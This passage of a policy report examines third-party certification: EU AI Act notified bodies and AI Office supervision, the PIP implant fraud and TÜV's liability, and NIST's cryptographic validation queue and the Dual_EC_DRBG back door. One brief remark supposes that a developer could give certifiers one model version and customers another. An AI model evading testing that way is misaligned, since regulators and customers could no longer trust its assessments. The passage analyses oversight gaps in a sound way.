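AI in regulated products is instead assessed under the laws for those products. For example, the manufacturer of a medical device that contains a high-risk AI system follows the assessment procedure in medical-device law, and that assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements. Jacobs and colleagues found that some product laws allowed procedures without an audit of the quality management system. The Commission proposed adding the audit, but its proposal would also have removed the rules on testing the AI system itself. Jacobs and colleagues warned that this would replace one gap with another.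 The European Parliament and Council kept both the audit and the testing rules in the final text, which largely meets that objection.

They raise another problem that the final text does not fix. AI in a product counts as high-risk only if the product law already requires third-party assessment. Medical-device law exempts most custom-made devices from that assessment, including some in its higher risk classes, so the AI Act's high-risk requirements don't apply to the AI in them either. The Omnibus also narrowed the product route by moving machinery to a group of products whose AI requirements the Commission will write into sector law. Eleven product laws remain under the AI Act's assessment rules, including those on toys, lifts and medical devices.

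| AI system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Biometric system, harmonised standards fully applied | The provider, or a notified body if the provider prefers |
| Biometric system, standards missing or only partly applied | A notified body |
| Biometric system for police, immigration or asylum authorities, where the Annex VII procedure applies | A market surveillance authority acting as notified body |
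| Other uses in Annex III, such as hiring and education | The provider |
| High-risk AI in a product under the eleven laws | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body |
| General-purpose model | No certifier; the AI Office supervises the provider |

### General-purpose models

The last row covers the models that AI safety institutes study. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the companies that make general-purpose models, which don't need a certificate from a notified body before releasing them. Since 2 August 2026, the office has been able to request technical documents, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyber attacks, chemical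 and biological incidents, and loss of control.

The EU has therefore chosen a supervisor for frontier models, since the office that tests them can also punish their makers. That office is small for the work. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 people just before its powers began. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts also helps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

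Notified bodies again have a role when a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model. The Omnibus puts most such systems under the AI Office too. If one of them needs third-party assessment, the AI Office is responsible for it, but the Commission must entrust the work to a notified body acting on its behalf. So if OpenAI used one of its models to build an emotion-recognition system for shops, and the system needed outside assessment, a notified body would examine it on behalf of the Commission, which could later fine OpenAI. OpenAI would pay the notified body directly, but the Commission could end the delegation at once if the work was poor, so the notified body would have a reason to satisfy the Commission as well as OpenAI.

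### When the enforcer is also the assessor

The Act makes an exception for biometric systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities. If the company in the stadium example sold its software to a police force and the Annex VII procedure applied, it could not choose a commercial notified body. Article 43 requires the market surveillance authority to act as the notified body instead. Under Article 74, that authority is a data-protection authority or another body with equivalent legal independence. The European Data Protection Supervisor acts as the notified body for systems that EU institutions will use.

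The likely reason is secrecy, since police forces would be reluctant to show a commercial certifier their watchlists and search methods. Combining the roles also means the enforcer knows the system from the start and does not depend on someone else's report. If it finds a fault during the assessment, it already has the power to act.

But an authority that has approved a police system would have to admit its own mistake before ordering the system's withdrawal. The provider may also be more guarded with an assessor that can later penalise it. The proposal for separate certifiers is meant to avoid these problems. The Act's high-risk rules do not yet apply, so there is no experience to show whether the problems outweigh the benefits of the arrangement.

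The exception is also narrow, because it applies only within the notified body's procedure. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards can still assess a police face-recognition system itself. Providers self-assess other police and migration tools in Annex III in any case, such as software that evaluates the reliability of evidence.

### Could a public institute qualify?

Article 31 does not require a notified body to be a private company. Paragraph 9 waives the insurance requirement if the member state assumes liability under national law or is "itself directly responsible for the conformity assessment", which makes sense only if a public body may do the work. The same provision appears in the EU's 2008 template for product laws, so it is not evidence that legislators were thinking of AI safety institutes.

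The other paragraphs are harder to satisfy. A notified body must exist under the national law of a member state and have legal personality, meaning it can hold rights and duties in its own name. A unit inside a ministry normally cannot. Britain's AISI meets neither requirement, because it is part of a government department and Britain is outside the EU. Article 39 allows bodies from non-EU countries to do this work only if their country has an agreement with the EU.

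Even an institute inside the EU would need to guard its independence. The Act counts deployers as operators, so a state that used a system and had an economic interest in it could create a conflict for its own institute. The ban on consultancy is also a difficulty, because institutes often help developers strengthen safeguards after finding a way around them. A notified body that gave such advice on a high-risk system could not credibly assess the repaired version. An institute might manage this by advising on frontier models and certifying only unrelated products, or by requiring its assessors to report failures without suggesting remedies.

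A member state could therefore probably make its AI safety institute a public notified body if it gave the institute its own legal identity and kept it separate from government purchasing. The institute could not also be the notifying authority, because Article 28 separates the two roles. It would also have to attract customers, because providers that need a notified body can generally choose any body designated for their type of system.

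An AI safety institute designated as a notified body could certify products such as a stadium's face-recognition software, but not the frontier models it was set up to study. The AI Office would still supervise those models without certification.

Article 84 is a closer match for the work institutes already do. It requires the Commission to designate "Union AI testing support structures", which test AI for public authorities, develop methods and give independent technical advice, but do not issue certificates. Their tasks come from the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, which limits its testing facilities to public clients, so a support structure would presumably work for regulators and not sell assessments to developers. This role resembles the reference laboratory more than the certifier. An institute in it would lose the leverage of refusing certificates, but it would not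 depend on developers for fees, and an authority with legal powers would be waiting for its results.

### The position in late 2026

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In late July 2026 the Omnibus postponed the Annex III rules to 2 December 2027 and the product rules to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council blamed the slow creation of national authorities and assessment systems, as well as late standards, which they still described as delayed in July 2026.

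National governments have delayed the notified bodies too. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most member states were behind schedule a week before their August 2025 deadline for naming authorities. Applicants cannot apply until their state has a notifying authority. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reported that some states' late appointments were delaying bodies that want to assess AI in medical devices. As a temporary measure, the Omnibus lets bodies already notified under product law assess the AI in those products if their earlier designation covered the AI Act's main requirements for independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

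Experienced certifiers were still waiting to be designated in October 2026. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* mentions seven organisations that offer or are developing AI assessments, but describes none of them as designated under the Act. In March, the Dutch accreditation council had accredited DEKRA, a German testing company, to assess all three types of biometric system in Annex III, but DEKRA had not announced a designation. Even if DEKRA is competent to examine the stadium's software, it cannot issue the certificate that the law requires until it is designated.

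The British Standards Institution (BSI) is in a similar position. ITWeb reported that it was already seeking designation when it announced its UKAS accreditation for management-system certificates. On 14 October 2026 it launched a pilot assessment for biometric AI that follows Annex VII, including the reviews of documentation and quality management. For now the pilot only helps companies prepare for the formal assessment they will still need from a designated body.

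BSI launched two voluntary schemes on the same day. One tests finished applications built on large language models, such as chatbots, for correct answers, factual consistency and toxic output. The other assesses how well a company manages the risks of a particular AI product, and companies that pass receive a certificate and may use BSI's Mark of Trust. The first scheme goes further than UL's document review because BSI tests the application itself. But the mark belongs to the second scheme, so a customer who sees it on a chatbot could wrongly assume that BSI had checked the chatbot's answers.

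The missing standards make the shortage of notified bodies more serious. Until providers have a full set of harmonised standards or common specifications to apply, every new biometric system must go to a notified body or, for police and similar users, to the market surveillance authority. Once that full set is available, most providers can assess their own systems and may no longer want to pay an outsider. Certifiers must therefore hire specialists now for a market that could shrink when the standards arrive, which may discourage smaller firms from applying to become notified bodies.

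The Omnibus also exempts many older systems. If a company lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the new rules apply, it can keep selling the same type and model without an assessment unless the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Stadium software that went on sale in November 2027 could stay on the market unassessed, while a more accurate competitor launched two months later would need the full assessment.

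## The PIP breast implants and the failure of a notified body

The AI Act borrowed its notified bodies from older EU product laws, under which they had already failed badly at least once. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast-implant maker, used unapproved silicone for more than seven years while TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing company, certified its products. Thousands of women have sued TÜV, and the scandal helped persuade the EU to rewrite its medical-device law.

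### What TÜV certified

France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, set out the chronology in *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023). PIP hired TÜV as its notified body, and in October 1997 TÜV approved PIP's quality system for designing, making and inspecting implants. TÜV renewed the approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007. In 2003 the EU moved breast implants into Class III, the highest-risk category of medical device, so PIP also had to submit its design. The design file specified a silicone gel from the supplier NuSil. TÜV certified the design on 15 March 2004, less than three weeks after PIP submitted it, and issued a second certificate in May 2009.

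A criminal investigation later established that PIP had been using a different gel since October 2002. TF1 Info's *Affaire PIP* describes it as an industrial silicone normally found in electronics. Many of the implants PIP made therefore did not match the design covered by the 2004 certificate.

TÜV's auditors visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017). They never had the implants examined. PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel when they heard an audit was coming, and the company deleted its purchases of that gel from its computer records.

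The French medical-products regulator, AFSSAPS, uncovered the fraud when it inspected PIP on 16 and 17 March 2010. PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. Because the implants could rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation, the French health ministry recommended that women have them removed as a precaution. In 2016 an appeal court found PIP's managers guilty of aggravated deception and fraud. The company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence.

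Estimates of the number of implants vary. TV5Monde's *Prothèses PIP* reports that PIP sold nearly a million defective implants between 2001 and 2010 and that about 400,000 women were affected, mostly in Latin America. W Radio's *Justicia de Francia ordena indemnizar a 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos* (2026) puts the number at about half a million. The higher figure fits better with 400,000 women, since most have two implants. PIP exported 84 per cent of its output to 64 countries, and the European certificate helped it enter those markets.

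### The missing gel

TÜV has always said that it could not have discovered the fraud within the task the law gave it. PIP did try to deceive its auditors, but it did so carelessly. It deleted the purchases of the unapproved gel but left its records of NuSil purchases accurate. Those records showed that PIP bought no NuSil gel in 2004, when it made about 20,000 of the implants that were supposed to contain it.

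The German courts worked from a finding that TÜV had never inspected PIP's business records. The French courts had more evidence because they could draw on the criminal investigation. They found that auditors had checked PIP's purchasing department on visits from November 2004 to February 2009. Auditors had also told investigators that verifying the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in a surveillance audit. So on the French account, TÜV's staff checked the purchasing department but failed to compare what PIP bought with what it made.

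TÜV argued that this comparison was harder than it sounds. An auditor would have had to pick out orders for one NuSil gel among many raw materials, work out how much gel each type of implant needed, and allow for existing stock and cancelled orders. TÜV said this work would have made sense only if there had already been some sign of a problem. It added that PIP's implants had ruptured about as often as other manufacturers' until late 2009, and that notified bodies did not receive the incident reports anyway.

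That is a fair defence of an auditor who misses a modest shortfall. It is much weaker for a year with 20,000 implants and no purchases from NuSil. The Cour de cassation accepted the lower court's view that this was an obvious anomaly and justified an unannounced visit. Such a visit would have exposed the gel, because PIP's staff hid it only when they had warning. Asking NuSil about its deliveries would also have been enough.

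The case is therefore weaker evidence about skilled fraud than its reputation suggests. If PIP had also forged its NuSil orders, an auditor would have needed the supplier's own figures or a chemical test of the gel to detect the fraud. An AI certifier would have a similar problem if a developer submitted one version of a model for testing and gave customers another. Studying the developer's documents, or even testing the submitted version thoroughly, would not reveal the switch.

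### The Schmitt judgment

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany on 1 December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that it would have discovered the wrong silicone if it had checked PIP's invoices and delivery notes. Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court reasoned that TÜV's contract was with PIP, that its work was not meant to protect patients, and that regular announced visits were enough when nobody suspected anything. On a further appeal, Germany's highest civil court asked the EU Court of Justice what the medical-device directive required of a notified body.

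The directive obliged TÜV to audit the quality system on PIP's premises, examine the design file and return periodically. It also allowed notified bodies to make unannounced visits and carry out tests during them, but the Court of Justice ruled in February 2017 that they had no general duty to make such visits, examine devices or go through a manufacturer's business records. TÜV could therefore have done everything the directive routinely required without testing an implant.

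The Court also limited this discretion. Notified bodies had to withdraw or restrict a certificate when a manufacturer stopped complying, and that duty would be a "dead letter" if they could ignore signs that a device might not comply. The Court held that they must act with all due diligence and, once they have evidence of possible non-compliance, take every step necessary to establish whether the certificate should stand.

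This gives a certifier some protection from hindsight, since nobody can blame it merely for not testing everything. But the rule depends heavily on what counts as evidence. An auditor who reads few records will find few discrepancies, and so will rarely have a duty to investigate further. The French courts dealt with this problem by holding TÜV responsible for a discrepancy that its auditors should have noticed in records they were already checking.

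On compensation, the Court disagreed with the German appeal court and held that notified bodies exist to protect the people who end up using the devices. But this purpose did not give them a right to sue under the directive. The directive required notified bodies to carry liability insurance but did not say when they would be liable to patients, so the Court left that to national law. National courts must treat such claims no less favourably than similar domestic ones and must not make them practically impossible to win.

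### Who compensates the patients

The Bundesgerichtshof, the German court that had asked the questions, dismissed Schmitt's appeal on 22 June 2017. German law then moved somewhat in patients' favour. In its *Urteil vom 27. Februar 2020*, the same court considered a claim against the notified body by a health insurer suing on rights transferred from patients. It held that notified bodies, as well as manufacturers, are supposed to protect the users of medical devices. It overturned a ruling against the insurer and sent the case back to Nuremberg.

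French courts disagreed over whether TÜV was liable. In 2013 the commercial court in Toulon held TÜV and its French subsidiary liable. TÜV paid €5.8 million in provisional compensation to about 1,700 women, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP*. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence then cleared both companies in 2015. The Cour de cassation overturned that decision in 2018 and sent the case to Paris. The Paris court held TÜV partly liable in 2021 but rejected many of the claims. TÜV's lawyer told Le Quotidien du Médecin that the decision contradicted both the Schmitt judgment and a Versailles ruling from a few months earlier.

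By then the court in Aix had changed its position in a second, larger group of cases. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) announced that the court had found TÜV liable and accepted claims from 13,456 women. The court rejected claims from 6,205 others because their documents did not prove that they had the model TÜV certified, so the certificate's scope limited which women could succeed in a claim against TÜV.

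The Cour de cassation confirmed in May 2023 that TÜV had breached its duties of control, prudence and vigilance. It also found a contradiction in the Aix decision, which made TÜV pay for harm from April 2001 onwards although the fraud began in late 2002 and the discrepancy the judges relied on dated from the November 2004 audit. It told the appeal court in Lyon to reconsider the damages. The starting date matters to women who received implants in the early years, and TÜV is still contesting it. A court in Nanterre awarded more than €10 million to 605 of 1,319 claimants and held that TÜV should have noticed the discrepancy from 2002. TÜV's lawyer said that the Cour de cassation had made no such ruling.

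The first final awards came on 29 January 2026, nearly sixteen years after the inspection that exposed PIP. The Toulon court ordered TÜV to pay 371 women, 341 of them British, between €6,000 and €47,000 each, as Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos* reports. Earlier payments had been advances pending medical assessments. The women's lawyer, Olivier Aumaître, expects similar decisions over the following two years. About 35,000 claimants have cases in the French courts.

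TÜV, the certifier, became the main target of lawsuits partly because most of the women had few alternatives. PIP was bankrupt, and its insurance covered only harm in France. In 2020, the EU Court of Justice found that this territorial limit was not unlawful discrimination on grounds of nationality, as Neumann explains in *Der Fall „TÜV Rheinland, Allianz“*.

There is a good argument for making certifiers liable in such cases. TÜV could have prevented much of the harm at little cost, and a certifier that may have to compensate patients has a financial reason to be accurate, as the fire insurers behind UL did. But the German appeal court that heard Schmitt's case feared that liability to every patient would have no practical limit. When the Cour de cassation reopened the litigation in 2018, Aumaître suggested a total of €6 billion in compensation, or €15,000 for each of 400,000 women, according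 to *Prothèses PIP* in Le Quotidien du Médecin. If certifiers expected such bills, some would stop assessing high-risk products and others would charge far more. The French compromise is to hold a certifier liable for missing what a careful auditor would have seen, although applying this standard has taken more than a decade of litigation.

### The fictitious hip

None of these rulings suggests that PIP chose TÜV because TÜV was lenient. In October 2012, the *Daily Telegraph* and the medical journal *BMJ* published an undercover investigation with better evidence that manufacturers could shop for an easy certifier.

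The reporters posed as representatives of a Chinese company that wanted to sell a hip replacement in Europe. Their device, the "Changi Total Metal Hip", existed only on paper, and they had based it on a metal-on-metal hip that its manufacturer had recalled worldwide for safety reasons. They presented it to 14 notified bodies in five countries, according to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012). A competent assessor who studied the file should have noticed the resemblance to the recalled hip.

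Bodies in Slovakia and the Czech Republic gave the hip provisional approval, according to Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation*. A representative of one notified body said they were on the side of manufacturers, not patients, and the body's fee depended on whether the product passed. This is worse than the arrangement at UL, where manufacturers paid the same whether they passed or failed. Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business* also reports allegations that staff at two bodies advised the reporters on how to make a Chinese hip look European or American. One meeting was in an office block in Seoul, which Cohen (2012), in *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval*, called an unlikely place to look for a European certifier.

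The notified bodies and their governments disputed parts of this. The Hungarian Government's *Investigation ends regarding certification procedure suspected of being inappropriate* reported that an official inquiry had found no certificate, contract or offer from a Hungarian body. *Team NB position regarding the Telegraph article* (2015), from the notified bodies' trade association, cited a code of conduct that its members had to follow.

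A provisional approval is also not a certificate, and the hip might have failed a full assessment. The reporters did not pick the 14 bodies at random from the roughly 70 then operating, so their results cannot show how many were lax. But a manufacturer looking for an easy assessment needs to find only one lax body, because its certificate is valid throughout the EU. The investigation showed that such a manufacturer would have had reason to keep looking. It could not show how often manufacturers did so, or whether dependence on their fees made assessors lenient. An experiment on pollution auditors in Gujarat directly tested the effect of this dependence.

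The same weakness appeared later with a different product. In a sting that Lenzer (2018) described in the *BMJ*, the Dutch journalist Jet Schouten persuaded notified bodies that the netting from a bag of mandarin oranges was surgical mesh.

### What the EU changed

The European Commission first issued non-binding advice, in 2013, on how notified bodies should conduct unannounced audits. It noted that the bodies had no established practice for these audits, although the directive had allowed them for twenty years. Regulation (EU) 2017/745, the Medical Device Regulation, then replaced the directive and made many of the optional checks compulsory. Its rules address the problems found at PIP and in the hip investigation quite closely.

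| Problem | Rule in Regulation 2017/745 |
|---|---|
| TÜV announced all its visits | Notified bodies must make an unannounced audit at least once every five years |
| Nobody tested the implants | During unannounced audits, assessors normally test a sample of products |
| Nobody compared gel purchases with output | For Class III devices, assessors test essential materials and, where appropriate, check that quantities bought match quantities made |
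| Auditors can grow too familiar with a manufacturer | A lead auditor should not normally audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row |
| Manufacturers could look for an easier assessor | They may not apply to two bodies at once for the same assessment, and must disclose earlier refusals and withdrawn applications |
| One body varied its fee with the result | Notified bodies must publish their standard fees |

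The regulation also changed who decides which organisations may become notified bodies. Under the directive, each member state largely decided this alone, so a lenient authority could admit a weak assessor to the whole European market. Now a joint team, normally one expert from the Commission and two from other member states, examines each applicant alongside the national authority. The team visits the applicant, reviews its staff and procedures, and takes part in later reassessments. All existing notified bodies had to reapply under the stricter criteria.

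The manufacturer still chooses the notified body and pays for its work. Disclosure of earlier refusals makes shopping around riskier, but it doesn't stop a manufacturer from picking the most lenient notified body first. The EU was relying on better supervision of notified bodies to contain the incentive to choose a lenient one. It also left patients' claims against notified bodies to national law, so a patient in Elisabeth Schmitt's position could still win in one country and lose in another.

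### The queue for certificates

These improvements strained the EU's capacity to certify medical devices. The EU had about 70 notified bodies for these devices in 2012, but only about 20 had qualified under the new regulation when it took full effect in May 2021. Stricter designation was one reason for the drop, and Brexit, which removed the British bodies, was another. The smaller group had to do longer assessments of new devices while replacing the certificates of thousands of products already on sale.

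Manufacturers could not get appointments in time, so the EU had to keep postponing its deadlines. Most certificates issued under the old directive were due to expire by May 2024, but legislators extended the transition to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for others, provided manufacturers applied for new certificates and met other requirements. A&O Shearman's *Medical devices* attributes the repeated extensions to a shortage of capacity at notified bodies. Without the extensions, hospitals would have lost useful devices because nobody was free to assess them. But each extension kept products on the market under certificates from a system the EU had judged inadequate.

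On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed to relax the regulation. *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation had concluded that the rules caused unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks. According to Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025), the proposal would set time limits for assessments and generally reduce the involvement of notified bodies. The proposal was still before the European Parliament and the member states in March 2026.

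Some of the changes would undo the response to PIP. Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025) lists less frequent surveillance audits, more remote audits, and unannounced audits only "for-cause", when there is a specific reason for concern. Morgan Lewis, a law firm that advises companies, welcomes the package, particularly a "structured dialogue" that would let notified bodies answer manufacturers' questions, which the current rules make difficult. This could save a manufacturer months of work on an application that was bound to fail, but it would also bring assessors closer to providing the consultancy that conflict-of-interest rules are meant to prevent.

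Remote audits may not be worse in every respect, because an auditor in another country can still compare purchases with production on a spreadsheet. The limit on unannounced audits is harder to defend, because it would largely restore the position in Schmitt, where an assessor had to act only when it had evidence of a problem. TÜV had such evidence in PIP's purchasing records from November 2004 and did not recognise it. A random visit would not have required anyone to notice the missing gel first.

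## NIST's validation of cryptographic modules: a government body that certifies

Unlike UL and TÜV Rheinland, which are private organisations, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a government agency, part of the US Department of Commerce, that issues certificates itself. Since 1995 it has run the Cryptographic Module Validation Program jointly with Canada. NIST also houses CAISI, the American AI safety institute, so the programme is the closest public precedent for an institute that certifies AI systems.

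A cryptographic module is the hardware, software or firmware that encrypts data, signs messages and protects the keys used for both. It can be a chip in an identity card or a software library in a web server. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016) counts more than 5,000 modules validated since the programme began.

### From laboratory to certificate

The current standard is FIPS (Federal Information Processing Standard) 140-3. According to NIST, it takes its requirements from one ISO/IEC standard and its test methods from another. A module must use approved algorithms, test itself when it starts and be able to erase its keys. The standard has four levels, and hardware at the higher levels must also resist physical tampering.

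The vendor hires a private laboratory accredited by NIST's own programme. Lawlor (2025), in *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process*, counts 23 such laboratories worldwide, including Lightship Security, which Lawlor runs. A computer can check some of the test results, because encrypting a given message with a given key and settings has only one correct output. Technicians also review the module's source code, check its source of randomness and test its functions. Lawlor estimates that testing takes two to four months.

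NIST's *Modules In Process* describes the next steps. The laboratory sends NIST its documents and a signed letter recommending validation. NIST collects a fee, and the programme's staff make a quick first check before the full review. The reviewers then send comments to the laboratory, which may have to do more tests. When both sides have resolved the comments, NIST assigns a certificate number and publishes the result.

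Certificate 5581, for the module that comes with the Go programming language, lists the approved algorithms, the security level (1, the lowest) and an expiry date of 12 November 2031. Under its caveat, the validation applies only when the module runs in its approved mode, and gives no assurance about the strength of keys that users load from elsewhere.

The certificate matters because US federal agencies that encrypt sensitive data must use validated modules. NIST treats data encrypted by anything else as unprotected plaintext. As with OSHA's rule for employers, the duty falls on the buyer. NIST can revoke a certificate, but it can't fine the vendor or stop it from selling the module to other customers.

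Unlike OSHA's laboratories, NIST's can only recommend a certificate, and a government reviewer reads the file before NIST issues one. NIST both accredits the laboratories and certifies the modules, which is an awkward combination, but it doesn't compete with the laboratories because it leaves the testing to them.

### More than a year in the queue

Modules usually spend longer waiting for the government than in the laboratory. SafeLogic, a company that sells validated software, estimated the wait in 2013 in a blog post, *The Post-Shutdown FIPS Validation Queue*. More recent figures come from Lawlor and from David Hawes, the programme's manager, quoted in CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026). The figures measure slightly different things, so the table gives only a rough history.

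| Date | Reported delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | 7.5 months in the queue | SafeLogic |
| October 2013 | About 10 months in the queue | SafeLogic |
| 2020 | Backlog of nearly two years | CyberScoop |
| October 2025 | 13 to 15 months in the queue | Lawlor |
| Early 2026 | Backlog of about six months; the last 30 validations took 348 days on average | CyberScoop |

A module can spend far longer waiting for a reviewer than being reviewed. According to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, which tracks NIST's public list, an Amazon security chip joined the queue in May 2025 and reached the final stage 377 days later. It spent 329 of those days waiting for a reviewer, 25 in review, and the remaining 23 on comments.

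Lawlor estimates that about 15 people run the programme. NIST as a whole lost more than 700 jobs after January 2025, including 89 in the laboratory responsible for validation. According to CyberScoop, Hawes told an advisory board on information security and privacy that the programme had shortened its queue "in spite of the loss". Government shutdowns in 2013 and 2025 also interrupted its work. Reviewers, often junior staff, have had to read hundreds of pages per module, many of them in unsearchable files. In *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, Celi, Calis and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for NIST, call the process "heavily manual" and say it does not keep pace with companies' product releases.

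In 2024 NIST tried a shortcut. Under its terms, vendors whose modules it had received before 1 January could request an interim validation, which lasted two years instead of five. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue* reproduces the plan to start in June and process the requests in their original order. atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* (2024) says the reviews were less rigorous and the certificates gave less assurance.

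The testing laboratories disagree about whether this helped. atsec wrote in late 2024 that the queue was much improved, but Lawlor said a year later that the interim certificates had not significantly reduced waiting times. The certificates also created more work for later, because with a queue of more than a year, a vendor with a two-year certificate had to start on its replacement almost at once.

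NIST is now trying to automate the review. Laboratories would submit evidence in a structured form, and software would immediately reject a file with inconsistent answers. The project started with software modules. In April 2026, Celi and colleagues published a draft guide to the tools. Hawes's ultimate goal is to validate a module in days. Automation should help with incomplete or contradictory paperwork, which wastes much of a reviewer's time, but it won't reveal a weakness that nobody thought to test for.

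The queue shrank in 2026, from 244 modules in process on 24 July (sec-certs, *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot*, 2026) to 182 on 24 November (NIST, *Modules In Process List*). Some of the drop may be because NIST is checking less. Lawlor reported in October 2025 that NIST planned "focused reviews" of certain modules, such as the simplest software, to clear the backlog.

### Approved versions and newer ones

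A validation covers an exact version of a module. Lawlor therefore advises vendors to freeze their code before testing, but the frozen code gets more out of date while the vendor waits.

Version 3.5 of OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts much of the world's web traffic, came out in April 2025 with new "post-quantum" algorithms, which should withstand attacks by future quantum computers. HackerNoon's *Lightship Security and the OpenSSL Corporation Submit OpenSSL 3.5.4 for FIPS 140-3* (2025) announced the submission to NIST that October. The certificate arrived in November 2026, about 19 months after the release (Hurst, 2026, *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*). Companies that use OpenSSL in their products then had to build in the validated version and test it. If they run it on an operating system the laboratory did not test, they are outside the tested configuration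 again.

The delay can be shorter. Geomys, which maintains the Go module, shipped the new version in February 2026 and had it certified nine months later. But in December 2026, when ordinary web browsers already used post-quantum encryption, Hurst found that only 23 of 854 FIPS 140-3 records covered either of the two main post-quantum algorithms. The rule was therefore keeping some of the strongest cryptography out of government, although it was meant to exclude only weak cryptography.

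Security patches cause a more urgent version of the problem. A vendor can fix a hole in a validated module in a day, but the fix changes the code. NIST has procedures for approving such updates, but until it approves one, the customer must choose between a validated module with a known hole and a repaired one without a valid certificate. SecurityInfoWatch's *Chainguard Moves to Close the FIPS Gap with OpenSSL 3.4 Module* (2026) describes one vendor's promise to submit an update for every vulnerability in its module, however minor. That shortens the vendor's part of the delay but not NIST's. EU law tries to avoid the difficulty by requiring a new assessment only after a "substantial modification", but this leads to arguments over what is substantial.

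A certificate can also lapse when nothing is wrong with the module. After 21 September 2026, NIST moved all certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, to a "historical" list. NIST lets agencies keep using those modules, but only in existing systems. In *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux*, Allison warned defence contractors that the change would weaken their evidence in security audits, which were due to become stricter on 10 November. Allison works for a company that sells a replacement, but the warning follows from NIST's wording.

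The modules were no weaker on 22 September than the day before. Retiring an old standard is still reasonable, because otherwise vendors could keep selling products built to its requirements forever, and vendors had been able to apply under the new standard since September 2020. However, waiting in the queue took up a good part of those six years, so some vendors that applied in time probably lost sales.

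### Dual_EC_DRBG: a weakness in the standard

Encryption keys are made from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In June 2006 NIST published four approved methods of generating random numbers. One, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the American government's communications and also breaks into other people's. The NSA therefore had an interest in strong cryptography for some users and weak cryptography for others.

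The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure in which multiplying a point by a number is easy and working backwards to find the number is practically impossible. The generator keeps a secret number, *s*, and works in two steps:

1. It multiplies Q by *s* and releases most of the resulting point's x-coordinate as its random output.
2. It multiplies P by *s* and uses the x-coordinate of that point as the next secret number.

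Whoever chose the points could have chosen them so that P = *d*Q for some number *d* that only they knew. They could then take the output, try the roughly 65,000 possibilities for the missing 16 bits, and recover the point *s*Q. Multiplying it by *d* gives *s*P, which contains the next secret number. With that number, they could predict all of the generator's later output.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two cryptographers at Microsoft, demonstrated this at a conference in August 2007. They showed that about 32 bytes of output would be enough, but were careful not to claim that anyone had kept *d*. NIST left the method in its standard. In September 2013, newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden that described an NSA effort to influence encryption standards, and *The New York Times* linked the documents to Dual_EC_DRBG. NIST advised against using the method within days and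 dropped it from the final revised standard in June 2015.

No public evidence proves that the NSA held *d*. Its research director wrote in 2015 that the agency should have stopped supporting the method once researchers pointed out the danger, and called its failure to do so regrettable. The weakness was exploitable whether or not the NSA held *d*. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper Networks discovered unauthorised code in its firewalls. Researchers found that someone had replaced Juniper's version of Q with another, which could have let them read customers' encrypted traffic.

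The validation programme could not catch the possible back door in Dual_EC_DRBG, because its laboratories check whether a module follows the standard, and a module that implemented the algorithm perfectly contained the back door and deserved to pass. The programme also made matters worse. The standard let vendors generate their own points, which would have removed the danger, but OpenSSL's maintainers said NIST had confirmed that a module needed the original points to be validated.

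In December 2013 OpenSSL's maintainers announced that their version of the method had a bug that prevented it from working at all, but it had still passed validation testing. They decided not to fix it, partly because changing validated code was expensive and nobody should have been using the method anyway.

NIST's outside advisers reviewed the affair in 2014 and told the agency to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. By law, NIST must still consult the NSA on security standards. Their separation was not enough in 2006, because NIST relied on the NSA's expertise and did not insist on knowing where P and Q came from.

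### ROCA: a weakness in certified chips

The failure known as ROCA had nothing to do with secret influence. RSA, a widely used encryption method, builds each public key by multiplying two large prime numbers, and its security depends on nobody being able to recover them. The German chipmaker Infineon used a shortcut to find primes faster on small, slow chips. Its software only produced primes of the form

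*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*),

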